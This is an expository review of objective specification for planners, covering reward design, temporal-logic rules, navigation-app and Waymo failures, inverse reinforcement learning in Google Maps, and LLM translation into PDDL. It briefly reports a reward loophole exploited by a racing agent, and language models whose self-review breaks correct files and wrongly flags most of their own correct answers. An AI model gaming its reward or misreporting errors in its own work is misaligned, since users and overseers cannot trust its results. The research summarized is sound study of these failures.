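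The incentives may have raised the failure rate. Booth and colleagues offered a bonus for the ten agents that performed best, which gave participants a reason to prefer reward functions that taught the agent quickly over ones that were right in every layout. The study also covered only one task. On the other hand, few real tasks have a correct reward function as short as "one point for every step without hunger".

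### Tuning a reward to one learner

In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, watched it and adjusted the numbers. A reward tuned this way may suit only the learner it was tuned on, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

To test how much a reward's performance depends on the learning algorithm and its settings, researchers trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same grid world and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.07 with the old one, so a reward's rank at one discount factor was almost no help in predicting its rank at the other. Changing the algorithm mattered just as much. Out of a possible million steps, one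 participant's reward produced 232,055 without hunger with one standard algorithm and 107 with another.

The evidence that participants themselves overfitted is weaker. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had passed over one of their own earlier rewards that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms, where "better" meant at least 20,000 extra steps without hunger over 5,000 training runs, or only 4 steps per 200-step run. The comparison shows that many people discarded a better reward, but it left out the algorithms and settings they had used, so it doesn't show that they chose the worse reward because it suited those.

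This kind of overfitting can't happen with a planner that always finds the best policy, except in the choice of discount factor. Real planners search approximately and look only a limited way ahead. An engineer who adjusts cost weights until a car drives well may therefore be compensating for a weakness in the search, and improving the search could then make the car drive worse.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

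Three of the grid-world researchers had already examined published rewards in Knox and colleagues' review of 19 driving papers. The review team devised eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward or cost function, and studied ten of the papers closely with help from their writers.

| Check | What to ask | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a style of driving and not only for results? | 13 of 19 used shaping |
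| Preference order | Does it rank two trips the way people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How likely a crash does it accept for the sake of arriving? | The other 2 accepted far too much risk |
| Loopholes | If a trained agent behaves badly, does the reward encourage it? | One clear case, in a racing game |
| Missing attributes | Does it leave out a result that matters, such as passenger comfort? | No count |
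| Redundant attributes | Does it count the same result twice, for example as collision damage and as repair costs? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers tune it to make their agent perform better? | All 8 teams that described their process had |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit the reward, discount factor, length of a time step or rules for ending a trip? | 9 of 10 omitted something |

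Failing one of the first four checks means that the reward has a flaw. Failing one of the last four is only a warning.

The shaping rewards include penalties for changing lanes or straying from the lane's centre and a bonus for overtaking. The behaviour they encourage usually goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A penalty for fuel use can discourage useful manoeuvres too, but that trade-off is worth making if the penalty is weighted correctly, because people want to save fuel, whereas nobody wants a car to stay in its lane for its own sake.

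Some shaping methods are safe because they guarantee that the extra rewards don't change which policies are best, but they require designers to keep those rewards separate from the real objective. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight described such a separation. Deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgment, and Knox and colleagues did not count two borderline papers among the 13.

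Shaping can create a loophole. In the racing game, the reward favoured the centre of the track, and the car stayed there even where a faster line was available. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because trial and error had already removed the obvious ones.

They object to designers changing the definition of a task to make a particular agent look better at it, but not to all tuning. Watching an agent may teach designers something about what they want, and then they should change the reward to match. Designers can also tune shaping rewards that they keep separate from the objective.

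Even a simple-looking attribute can be hard to define. If a reward measures progress as the share of the route that a car has covered, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues prefer the second taxi. Rewarding only arrival would fix this example, but it would treat a drop-off one street from the destination the same as one in a remote area.

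### What crash rate does a reward accept?

Knox and colleagues' preference check compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator popular with researchers, gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage and 2 points for ending up entirely in the wrong lane. They estimated that a car that crashes after 500 metres scores 501 points and a parked car scores 0.

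In two papers, the reward function ranks a crash below staying parked. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how likely a crash would have to be before the reward favoured staying parked. One of the papers is about crossing a road junction, with a reward of −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a waiting car runs out of time after 20 seconds.

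| Outcome | Calculation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Never moves | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |

If $p$ is the probability of crossing safely, the reward is indifferent between trying and waiting when

$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835.$$

The reward therefore favours crossing as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one in six crossings. If a crossing is about 20 metres long, this threshold is one crash every 110 metres.

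Other assumptions change the number but not the conclusion. Knox and colleagues left out discounting, which they regard as part of the learning method. If the paper's discount factor of 0.99 counts as part of the objective, the limit is about one crash in eight crossings. If a car that never moves scores 0, because nobody sent it out, the limit is about one crash in 14 crossings.

The second paper's reward allows about one crash per kilometre. (The appendix gives the crash score as −515.71, which omits the penalty for speed. The correct score is about −2,342, and the published result follows from that figure.) This reward was the most cautious of the nine, yet it allows crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. To match that driver's crash rate, the junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.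 The comparison is a little unfair because junctions are more dangerous than the average stretch of road, but that doesn't explain a gap of thousands of times.

Researchers have a reason to keep crash penalties small, since an untrained agent that is penalized heavily for every crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. A planner with a good model doesn't need to crash to learn, so anyone who reuses such a reward as a planner's cost function keeps the small penalty without the reason for it. To find the true value, Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

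The 19 papers date from 2017 to 2020. Finding out whether driving research has improved since then would take a similar audit of newer papers.

### Writing rules in temporal logic

Some planners take rules in place of numerical rewards. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, expresses such rules with operators for "always" (G), "eventually" (F), "in the next step" (X) and "until" (U). "Never enter the ward, and get to the clinic" becomes

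$$\mathbf{G}(\neg\text{ward}) \wedge \mathbf{F}(\text{clinic}).$$

The planner then looks for any behaviour that satisfies the formula. This avoids the problem of weights, but a small mistake in the formula can change the task. Without the G, the first half of the rule applies only at the start of the trip, when the robot is still at the pharmacy, so the robot may drive through the ward afterwards.

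In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people to translate English sentences into LTL. The participants were two groups of students who had taken a course that covered LTL, and 29 researchers with some experience of it. The most common mistake was leaving out "always".

| Group | Wrong when writing formulas | Wrong when reading formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
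| Researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| Students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

These percentages are probably higher than the error rates for ordinary rules, because Greenman and colleagues picked questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round. The students could also check only the formulas' syntax, not the formulas' meaning.

About half of the students in 2021 also overlooked that "$x$ until $y$" requires $y$ to happen eventually. Suppose the hospital staff want the robot to stay out of the ward until a nurse gives permission, and write $\neg\text{ward}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{permission}$. If no nurse ever gives permission, the robot breaks the rule whatever it does, so the planner will report that the task is impossible. Other people wrongly believed that $x$ has to stop when $y$ begins, or attached a condition to the wrong step.

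People can write a correct formula despite a misconception. Someone who forgets that "until" guarantees $y$ may add a separate requirement that $y$ eventually happens, which is redundant but harmless. Some people who answer correctly may therefore have a misunderstanding that will matter in another task.

### Can people tell whether a rule is safe?

Supporters of temporal logic often argue that people can read the rules and check them before a robot acts on them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at 25 papers that made such claims. None had tested its claim on anyone other than its own researchers.

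Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 people from the general public and from research groups that work with formal logic. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical limits and time windows to the operators above. Each participant saw maps of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a rule for the blue team's robot. To win, the robot had to avoid the other team's players, fetch the flag and bring it home. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey the rule.

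On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%, but half of the rules were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%.

People usually judged valid rules correctly but misjudged rules that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped checking once they found one winning plan. But even one losing plan makes a rule unsafe, because a planner may return any plan that satisfies the rule.

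Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right. There were only 13 of them, and none had practised this task. Their overconfidence is still worrying, because an organisation would probably ask people like them to approve its rules.

### Do explanations and examples help?

Siu and colleagues presented some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but they were not significantly more accurate with either alternative than with the formulas. With the English text, they no longer had to interpret the symbols, but they still had to think through every plan that the rule allowed, which was the hard part.

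Automatic paraphrases can also be unclear. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues built an online tutor that describes formulas in English (*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, 2025). The tutor handles common patterns well, but it turns one short formula into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". They admit that such sentences are confusing.

More promisingly, their tutor responds to a wrong choice of formula by showing the user a sequence of events that satisfies either the chosen formula or the right one, but not both. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong, most often because they misunderstood "always". Those figures confirm which mistakes are common but don't show whether the tutor reduces them. The tutor can also produce its examples only because it already knows the right formula, and a supervisor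 checking her own rule has no correct formula to compare it with.

People can look for examples themselves. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL* with 55 people and a similar game that had only two possible answers. One group just judged the rules. Two other groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a rule before they could approve it, or one losing route before they could reject it. One of these two groups also learned immediately whether each route obeyed the rule.

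| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but with about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the effect of drawing routes with feedback on accuracy could be anywhere from a 6-point drop to a 16-point gain.

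The exercise may also have misdirected participants' attention by letting them approve a rule after drawing three winning routes, which don't show that the rule is safe. For unsafe rules, wrong answers came with correctly drawn routes more often than right answers did, which would be expected if people found some winning routes and stopped looking. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the rule would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for such borderline cases and show them to the person checking.

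The tool STL Debugger generates examples of behaviour that fits a formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how a team used it while turning dangerous traffic situations from an international standard into formulas. Although the team had a background in logic, they found that the examples helped them notice where their formulas differed from what they meant. This is encouraging, but it is one team's experience rather than a controlled comparison.

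In the method from *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), users label example runs as acceptable or unacceptable and don't have to read formulas. The program keeps a list of every formula, up to a certain size, that is consistent with the labels so far. It then picks two formulas from the list, finds a run that satisfies only one of them, and asks the user to label it. Either label eliminates at least one formula.

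In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. One candidate rule requires only some delivery after each pickup. The program prompts the user to accept or reject a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, which satisfies this rule. The user rejects the run, so the program discards the rule.

Across 36 target rules, the program found the right one every time when it compared all the remaining candidates. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 when it was limited to runs that could happen in a given environment. Labeling runs could help the hospital staff who believe the robot can't open the ward doors. They wouldn't think to write a rule about the ward, but they could reject a run in which the robot wakes the patients.

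In these experiments, a simulated user who never made mistakes supplied all the labels. A real nurse might mislabel a run, and one wrong label would remove the right formula from the list. The program also needs a suitable vocabulary. If its runs record only the robot's location and not whether patients are asleep, the nurse may not notice anything wrong with the trip through the ward.

The simplest way to check a numerical reward is to run the planner and watch what it does. Testing all 12 layouts of the grid world would have exposed all 16 faulty rewards, if their designers recognised the bad behaviour. Testing only an easy layout would have missed 11 of them.

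### From research tasks to deployed systems

These percentages don't estimate how often deployed planners have the wrong objective. The driving rewards came from research in simulators, and their designers were mostly trying to show that a learning method worked. A company with cars on the road has more time, more reviewers and far more to lose. Driving planners also commonly discard plans that they predict will end in a collision and then score the rest, so a small collision penalty may do less damage there than in a learner guided only by its reward.

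In other respects the research tasks were easier than real ones. Participants in the grid-world and capture-the-flag studies knew exactly what success meant, so the researchers could mark their answers, but a driving objective has to balance passengers, pedestrians, other drivers and the law. The rules in the first capture-the-flag study contained at most 49 symbols, fewer than most practical robots would need.

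The kinds of mistake people make are more likely to carry over to other settings than the rate at which they make them. Students and researchers both left out "always", and Siu and colleagues found signs of the same bias towards approval when they reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but that alone wouldn't reveal a losing plan nobody had thought of.

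Outsiders can seldom inspect a company's cost function, so they can't easily find out how common these mistakes are in practice. The company can check the function in an afternoon by comparing how it scores a safe trip, a crash and a parked car.

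## How do route planners come to send people the wrong way?

Deployed cost functions are usually secret, but some information about those used in road navigation is public. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) described one they built for the widely used app. When a navigation app sends drivers somewhere dangerous, press reports and court filings sometimes give enough detail to tell whether the map or the cost function was wrong.

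### A graph, a cost and a search

A route planner stores the road network as a graph. In the simplest version, every junction is a node, and every stretch of road between two junctions is an edge with a weight, mostly its expected travel time. The planner searches for the path with the lowest total weight.

Suppose a driver wants to get from a village to a town. The drive takes 4 minutes to a crossroads and another 9 from there over a bridge to the town. An old mill is 7 minutes from the village, 2 from the crossroads and 8 from the town. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard search method, records the shortest time found so far to each place. At each step it picks the unfinished place with the lowest time, makes that time final, and checks whether going through that place gives a quicker route to its neighbours.

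| Time made final | Crossroads | Mill | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village, 0 | 4 | 7 | None yet |
| Crossroads, 4 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Mill, 6 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Town, 13 | 4 | 6 | 13 |

When the algorithm gets to the mill, it finds a second route to the town, but that one takes 14 minutes, so it keeps the 13-minute route over the bridge. It can treat a time as final because no road takes negative time, so going through a place further away can't be quicker.

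In the Google Maps version, each road segment is a node and each permitted turn is an edge, so the planner can penalize a U-turn as well as a slow road. Barnes and colleagues started from travel times predicted from past traffic, plus penalties engineers had tuned by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

The graph is the transition model, since it determines where a driver can go next, and the costs are the objective. Travel time belongs partly to both, because it is a forecast about the world used in the objective. A cost of 9 for the bridge road could be wrong because the drive really takes 15 minutes, or because people would happily drive 5 minutes longer to avoid the road even though it does take 9. Closed roads can also be represented in either part, since the search returns the same route whether the planner deletes a closed road from the graph or gives it an infinite cost.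 The distinction still matters for repairs, because a survey of the roads can't determine what drivers want.

### Bridges that were not there

If the bridge in the example has collapsed and nobody has updated the graph, the planner will still send drivers to it because that route is one minute faster in the graph.

Philip Paxson drowned on 30 September 2022 after driving off a bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, that a flood had washed out in 2013. NewsNation's *Family sues Google after father drives off bridge to his death* reports that the night was dark and rainy and that Paxson was new to the area. A year after his death, his family sued Google for negligence, alleging that Google Maps had directed him over the bridge, as Schoenbaum (2023) reported for the Associated Press. SAN's *Family sues Google over man's death after he followed Maps' directions* reports that the family also sued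 the owners of the land, claiming that there were no signs or barriers.

The court filing includes emails from another Hickory resident, who had used the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to report that it was directing drivers over the collapsed bridge. In November 2020, Google confirmed that it had received her report and was reviewing it. The suit alleges that Google took no further action. Google's spokesperson expressed sympathy and told Schoenbaum's agency that the company was reviewing the lawsuit. There seems to be no public report of a ruling or a settlement, so the family's account remains an allegation.

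Three men on their way to a wedding died in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh on 24 November 2024 when their car fell from a partly built bridge into the Ramganga river. Police said Google Maps had led the driver onto the unsafe route (Rediff, 2024). Many people were saying at the time that the app showed the bridge as the fastest way, according to Padmakumar's *3 Dead After Car Falls Off Incomplete Bridge In UP* (2024). The entrance had no barriers or warning sign, according to Kumar's *Three killed as Google Maps leads car to unfinished bridge*.

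Deccan Herald reported that police opened a case against four public works engineers and an unnamed Google Maps official. Google then removed the route from its map and the public works department sealed the bridge, according to ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident* (2024). It is unclear whether anyone had warned Google beforehand, and no outcome of the police case seems to be public.

In both places, a planner that allowed for errors in its map might have helped, whereas better search or traffic forecasts would not have. Suppose an hour of a driver's time is worth $20 and a life is worth $11.6 million, the US Department of Transportation's figure. A death is then equivalent to about 35 million minutes of driving. If one in a thousand drivers who reach the missing bridge is killed, sending a driver there is as bad, on average, as adding about 35,000 minutes to the trip. To save one minute,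 the planner should use the bridge only if the chance that it is missing is below about one in 35,000.

A single message from a local resident raises the chance far above that. The numbers are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion. Acting on every message would let pranksters close roads, which is presumably one reason Google reviews messages first. But the planner could avoid a reported bridge during the review, which would add a little time to most trips.

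### Roads that were empty for a reason

During the Los Angeles wildfires of December 2017, navigation apps sent drivers towards streets with light traffic. Some of those streets were empty because fires were burning nearby, as Inverse's *California Fires* (2017) explains. The streets existed and a car could probably have driven along them as quickly as the apps predicted, but the apps did not penalise routes that passed near a fire.

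The Los Angeles police warning was milder than many headlines suggested. Jalopnik's *LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps* reports that the advice was a precaution and that police knew of no specific driver an app had led to a fire. Police told CBS News that people could keep using the apps but should be careful with them near the fires.

HotHardware's *Google's Waze Navigation Rerouting AI Directed Drivers Through Raging California Wildfires* describes a USA Today reporter looking for a route to the Getty Center museum after the fires had closed the usual road. Waze, a navigation app owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, chose a route through backstreets that a police officer had blocked because it led into the fire. The graph was wrong here as well, since it still showed a closed road as open.

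According to Carrier Management (2017), an insurance trade publication, Waze responded by working with the city's transport department and marking about 150 road segments as closed, but it struggled to keep up with the fast-moving fires. The closures corrected the road graph but didn't change how Waze ranked routes, so a street near the fire that nobody had closed yet would still have ranked well. A penalty for danger could have steered drivers away sooner, but Waze would have needed a forecast of where the fire was going.

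A cost function can also leave out effects on people outside the car. *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes* (Segarra, 2018) reported that residents of one of the steepest streets in the Los Angeles area blamed Google Maps and Waze for an increase in crashes there. The apps were helping drivers avoid heavy traffic, and the street was open to those drivers. Residents' impressions don't establish how many of the crashes the apps caused. But even if the apps caused none, a planner that minimises travel time gives no weight to the effects on a residential street, just as the hospital robot gives no weight to the effects on the ward if its cost function counts only minutes.

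### Robotaxis on the wrong road

A robotaxi has no driver to notice a bad route, so its routing errors are harder to separate from perception failures, where the car doesn't recognise what is in front of it.

In a fairly harmless case in May 2026, empty cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept entering a dead-end street in Atlanta, turning round and leaving. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* attributes this to a routing error, and CarScoops, a car news site, reported up to 50 cars in an hour. Waymo told WSB-TV (2026) that it had "already addressed this routing behavior", but didn't explain it. The cars evidently had no trouble driving on the street, so the fault could have been in the map, or in a cost function that gave too small a penalty for sending empty cars down a residential street.

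Waymo's recalls involve more danger and are explained more fully. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes the company's filings, including *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on flooded roads and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on construction zones. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) summarises the documents for a later recall over closed freeway lanes.

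| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's explanation | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An empty car came to a flooded road and drove on at reduced speed | It detected the water but didn't stop | Restricted driving in risky weather and changed its maps |
| 11 and 19 April | Cars entered planned construction zones in Phoenix six times | They didn't recognise signs closing the ramps | Improved recognition and advance information about planned closures |
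| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes | They wrongly put avoiding other hazards first, failed to recognise the zone, or both | Gave construction zones higher priority and made cars slow down when unsure |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes | Unusual circumstances | Stopped all freeway trips while it works on a fix |

In the flood incident, the car detected the water, so perception did not fail. The car may have given too little weight to the danger, which would be an error in the objective, or wrongly predicted that it could get through, which would be an error in the transition model. Waymo left the field for the cause blank on the form.

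In Phoenix the cars failed to recognise the signs, but the roadworks were planned in advance, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars off those ramps. The San Francisco incidents seem to be at least partly due to wrong weights, though Waymo's wording doesn't make clear how many of the seven cars ranked the hazards badly and how many missed the construction zone.

All of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software by 29 June, so the autumn incidents happened after the repair. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in them, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). But California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then halted freeway trips across the country. A separate recall, over police officers' hand signals, is closer to a perception problem. It followed a collision in which a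 car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer.

Waymo responded to the flood and the closed lanes by stopping its planner from using certain roads. Waze did the same during the fires, as did Google after the deaths in Uttar Pradesh. Removing roads is quick, and it works whether the error was in the graph, the cost function or the car's perception. But the planner can't use those roads when they are safe, and any gap in its cost function remains.

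### Learning the cost from drivers

Barnes and colleagues tried to improve the cost function by using the routes drivers take to infer what they want. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning because it works backwards from behaviour to a reward.

The method starts with the existing costs and predicts how a driver would make each recorded trip. It then compares the prediction with the real trip and adjusts the reward's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

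$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\tau(s,a)-\rho^\theta(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a).$$

Here $\rho_\tau$ is how often the real trip used each segment and turn, $\rho^\theta$ is how often the prediction did, and $r_\theta$ is the reward, or negative cost. Both $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho^\theta$ are undiscounted occupancy frequencies. The method lowers a road's cost if drivers use it more than predicted and raises it if they use it less. In the village example, if everyone drove by the mill, the method would raise the cost of the bridge road and lower the costs on the mill route until the mill route had the lower total cost.

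Predicting a driver's route requires a model of how people choose. One older approach assumes that drivers always take the best route, which is quick to compute but works poorly on noisy data. Another assumes that they take any route with a probability proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is the route's total reward. This handles noise better but takes far more computation. Barnes and colleagues combined the two, so that their simulated driver considers all the possibilities for the next few segments and follows the best route after that. Looking ten segments ahead gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with the second approach.

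The scale was unusual for this kind of research. The graph had 200 million states, and the training data contained 110 million trips. The largest model had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them adjustments to individual pieces of road. These are the worldwide results for cars:

| Cost function | Routes that matched the driver's exactly | Average overlap with the driver's route |
|---|---|---|
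| Travel time only | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Learned from trips | 49.6% | 72.1% |

The published gain of 16% is relative to the hand-tuned version and amounts to just under 7 percentage points. An exact match is a strict test, since the average car trip covers about 100 segments and one different turn counts as a failure. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which Barnes and colleagues could test only in nine metropolitan areas, exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. The hand-tuned penalties had produced slightly fewer exact matches for two-wheelers than travel time alone.

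Most of the improvement came from learning about particular roads. In the same nine areas, routes planned with the hand-tuned costs matched 42.7% of car trips. Relearning the weights of general features such as travel time and road type raised this to 45.5%, while a separate adjustment for every piece of road raised it to 49.3%. The full model, which also included a neural network, reached 50.3%.

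Some of these adjustments compensated for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers kept using the road, and the model learned a large bonus that cancelled the mistaken cost. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable where posts blocked the way, and the model learned a large penalty. Barnes and colleagues found these examples by looking for the largest adjustments, so they don't show how often the method compensates for map errors, but they do show that it can correct for the same kind of error as a missing bridge. However, the correction is in the model rather than the map. If somebody later fixed the Nottingham map without retraining the model, the leftover bonus could make the road look better than it is.

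### What route choices can't reveal

Drivers' choices alone aren't enough to distinguish what they want from what they believe about the roads, as with the nurse who never sends the robot over the footbridge. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that several reward functions can produce the same trips. This ambiguity is harmless while the roads stay the same, but it can matter when they change. For example, if all the steep streets in a city are narrow, the planner may learn to avoid narrow streets when drivers actually dislike hills. If the city then widened a steep street, the planner would send people up it.

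The trips also came from people who were using Google's navigation at the time. A driver who follows the app's suggestion without thinking looks the same in the data as one who prefers that route, so the method may partly learn to favor the routes that earlier versions of the app suggested. Drivers who don't know an area depend on the app most, so their trips probably reveal the least about what they would have chosen themselves.

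Cleaning the data may remove some of the most useful evidence. Barnes and colleagues left out trips that contained loops or were unusually long, a sensible way to remove aimless driving and faulty recordings. But a driver who reaches a missing bridge, turns round and finds another way may well produce such a trip. Quiet roads have few trips to learn from even before cleaning, and two weeks of data will seldom include a wildfire.

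More data from drivers would help with rare events, but not with harm to other people. Drivers who take a shortcut past somebody's house show that they want to save time, and a planner that learns from them will recommend the shortcut more often. Google would have to ask the residents to find out how much the traffic bothers them.

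## Do language models translate instructions into planning problems faithfully?

A supervisor who can't write PDDL can describe a task in ordinary language and let a language model write the files. A symbolic planner then searches for a plan, and any plan it returns is correct for those files, but not necessarily for the original instruction. In most of the research, a person supplies the domain file, which defines the actions, and the language model writes only the problem file.

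### A solvable file for the wrong task

Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, lie on a table, and someone asks a robot arm to build a tower with A on B and B on C.

| Goal in the file | What the planner does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A on B, B on C | Puts B on C, then A on B | Correct |
| A on B, B on C, C on the table, nothing on A | The same | Correct |
| A on B | Puts A on B and stops | Solvable but wrong |
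| A on B, B on A | Finds no plan | Unsolvable |

The longest goal works as well as the short correct one because its extra facts hold in any finished tower. The goal with a single condition is dangerous because it produces no error message. Wrong initial facts can cause the same problem. If the file wrongly lists B as already on C, the planner moves only A, and the real robot ends up with a tower of two blocks even though the goal was correct.

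Comparing the file word for word with a reference would catch these errors but also reject some correct files. Zuo and colleagues built Planetarium, a benchmark of 145,918 task descriptions with reference files, and designed an equivalence test for it that accepts correct files even when their wording differs from the reference.

The test turns each file into a graph with a node for every object and every fact. Lines connect each fact to its objects, and labels record the type of fact, the order of the objects, and whether the fact belongs to the initial state or the goal. The test then adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, which makes the two correct goals above identical. Finally, it checks whether the objects in the two files can be matched one-to-one so that the graphs are the same. A file that calls the blocks X, Y and Z can therefore still pass.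 If the instruction asks only for "a tower of three blocks", the test compares the initial states and the goals separately, so it doesn't matter which block goes where.

Zuo and colleagues prove that two files pass the check exactly when they describe the same planning problem. But working out the implied goal facts efficiently requires a separate routine for each domain, and they wrote routines for only three: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, and painting floor tiles.

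### Better models and a faulty benchmark

In a 2024 test on the Planetarium benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote solvable planning problems for 94.4% of the descriptions tested, but only 24.8% of the problems it wrote were correct. About three in four of the solvable problems therefore described a different task from the one GPT-4o was given.

The best models have since improved a lot. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave 300 Planetarium problems to four newer models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 239 (80%) right at the first attempt. Fifty-eight of the problems had no right answer, so it missed only three of the 242 that did.

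Those 58 were floor-tile problems whose texts contradicted their own reference files. Instead of giving a robot's position, the texts had sentences like "The robot is at tile robot1", and they reversed which of two neighbouring tiles was above or to the right of the other. The models copied these statements into their files, which the benchmark marked wrong. Both faults appear in exactly half of the 6,172 floor-tile texts. Software had generated the texts and marked the answers, so nobody had needed to read them. After Vaccarino and colleagues corrected the 58 texts, Sonnet translated 49 of them correctly.

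The faulty texts make up about a fifth of Planetarium's full test set, too few to explain GPT-4o's low score. The 2024 and 2026 results come from different samples and probably different prompts, so they are evidence of a large improvement but don't measure it exactly.

Smaller models still made many errors on the answerable problems. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku 4.5 got about 72% right, and the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B about 19%. Every wrong file from Sonnet and Haiku ran without an error. Sonnet was also tested on an easy kind of translation, in which the model receives the domain file, the texts follow templates, and the tasks are standard in planning research.

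### Repairs that break correct files

A common way to catch mistakes is to ask the language model to review and rewrite its own file. Vaccarino and colleagues found that this can break more files than it fixes. Across planning, logic and constraint problems, self-review broke 11.8% of the correct files. On the planning problems alone, it broke 254 correct files and fixed 159 wrong ones, and Sonnet's score fell from 80% to 70%.

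The reviewing model has only the instruction and the file, so it has no new evidence about where any mistake is. It usually reports one anyway. On the logic problems, the two Claude models objected to 91% of their own correct answers.

Vaccarino and colleagues' alternative, a program called DRAGO, replaces the review with fixed checks that need no reference file. It looks for conflicts between the planning problem and the domain file, such as undeclared objects or facts with the wrong number of arguments. It also tests whether the goal is reachable. To do this quickly, it assumes that actions never make a fact false. If a goal fact is unreachable even under that assumption, it is unreachable in the real problem too. A full search, limited to ten seconds, can also prove that a combination of goal facts is impossible, such as A on B and B on A. Finally, DRAGO compares numbers in the text with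 the file. If the text mentions three tiles, for example, the file should declare three.

When a check fails, the language model receives a description of the fault and proposes a rewrite. DRAGO keeps the rewrite only if the file is valid, the total weight of its faults has gone down, and no new kind of fault has appeared. The rewrite can change the number of objects only towards a number given in the text, and it must have at least as many goal facts as before. Otherwise a model could repair an unsolvable file by deleting the hard part of the goal. A drawback is that DRAGO also rejects a rewrite that only deletes a goal fact the model had invented.

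DRAGO broke 1.3% of the correct files across all three kinds of problem. On the planning problems, it broke 12 files and fixed 104. It raised the planning score of the open model Gemma 4 31B by eight points, but Sonnet's by less than a point, since Sonnet had almost nothing left to fix. The checks seem to matter more than the acceptance rule, because Sonnet still lost about five points on the planning problems when Vaccarino and colleagues applied the rule to self-review.

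### Why an omitted condition escapes

None of DRAGO's checks would catch the blocks file whose only goal is to have A on B. The file fits the domain, a planner can solve it, and it declares the right number of blocks. DRAGO never compares the goal with the original instruction, and its rule against removing goal facts doesn't add facts that were missing from the start.

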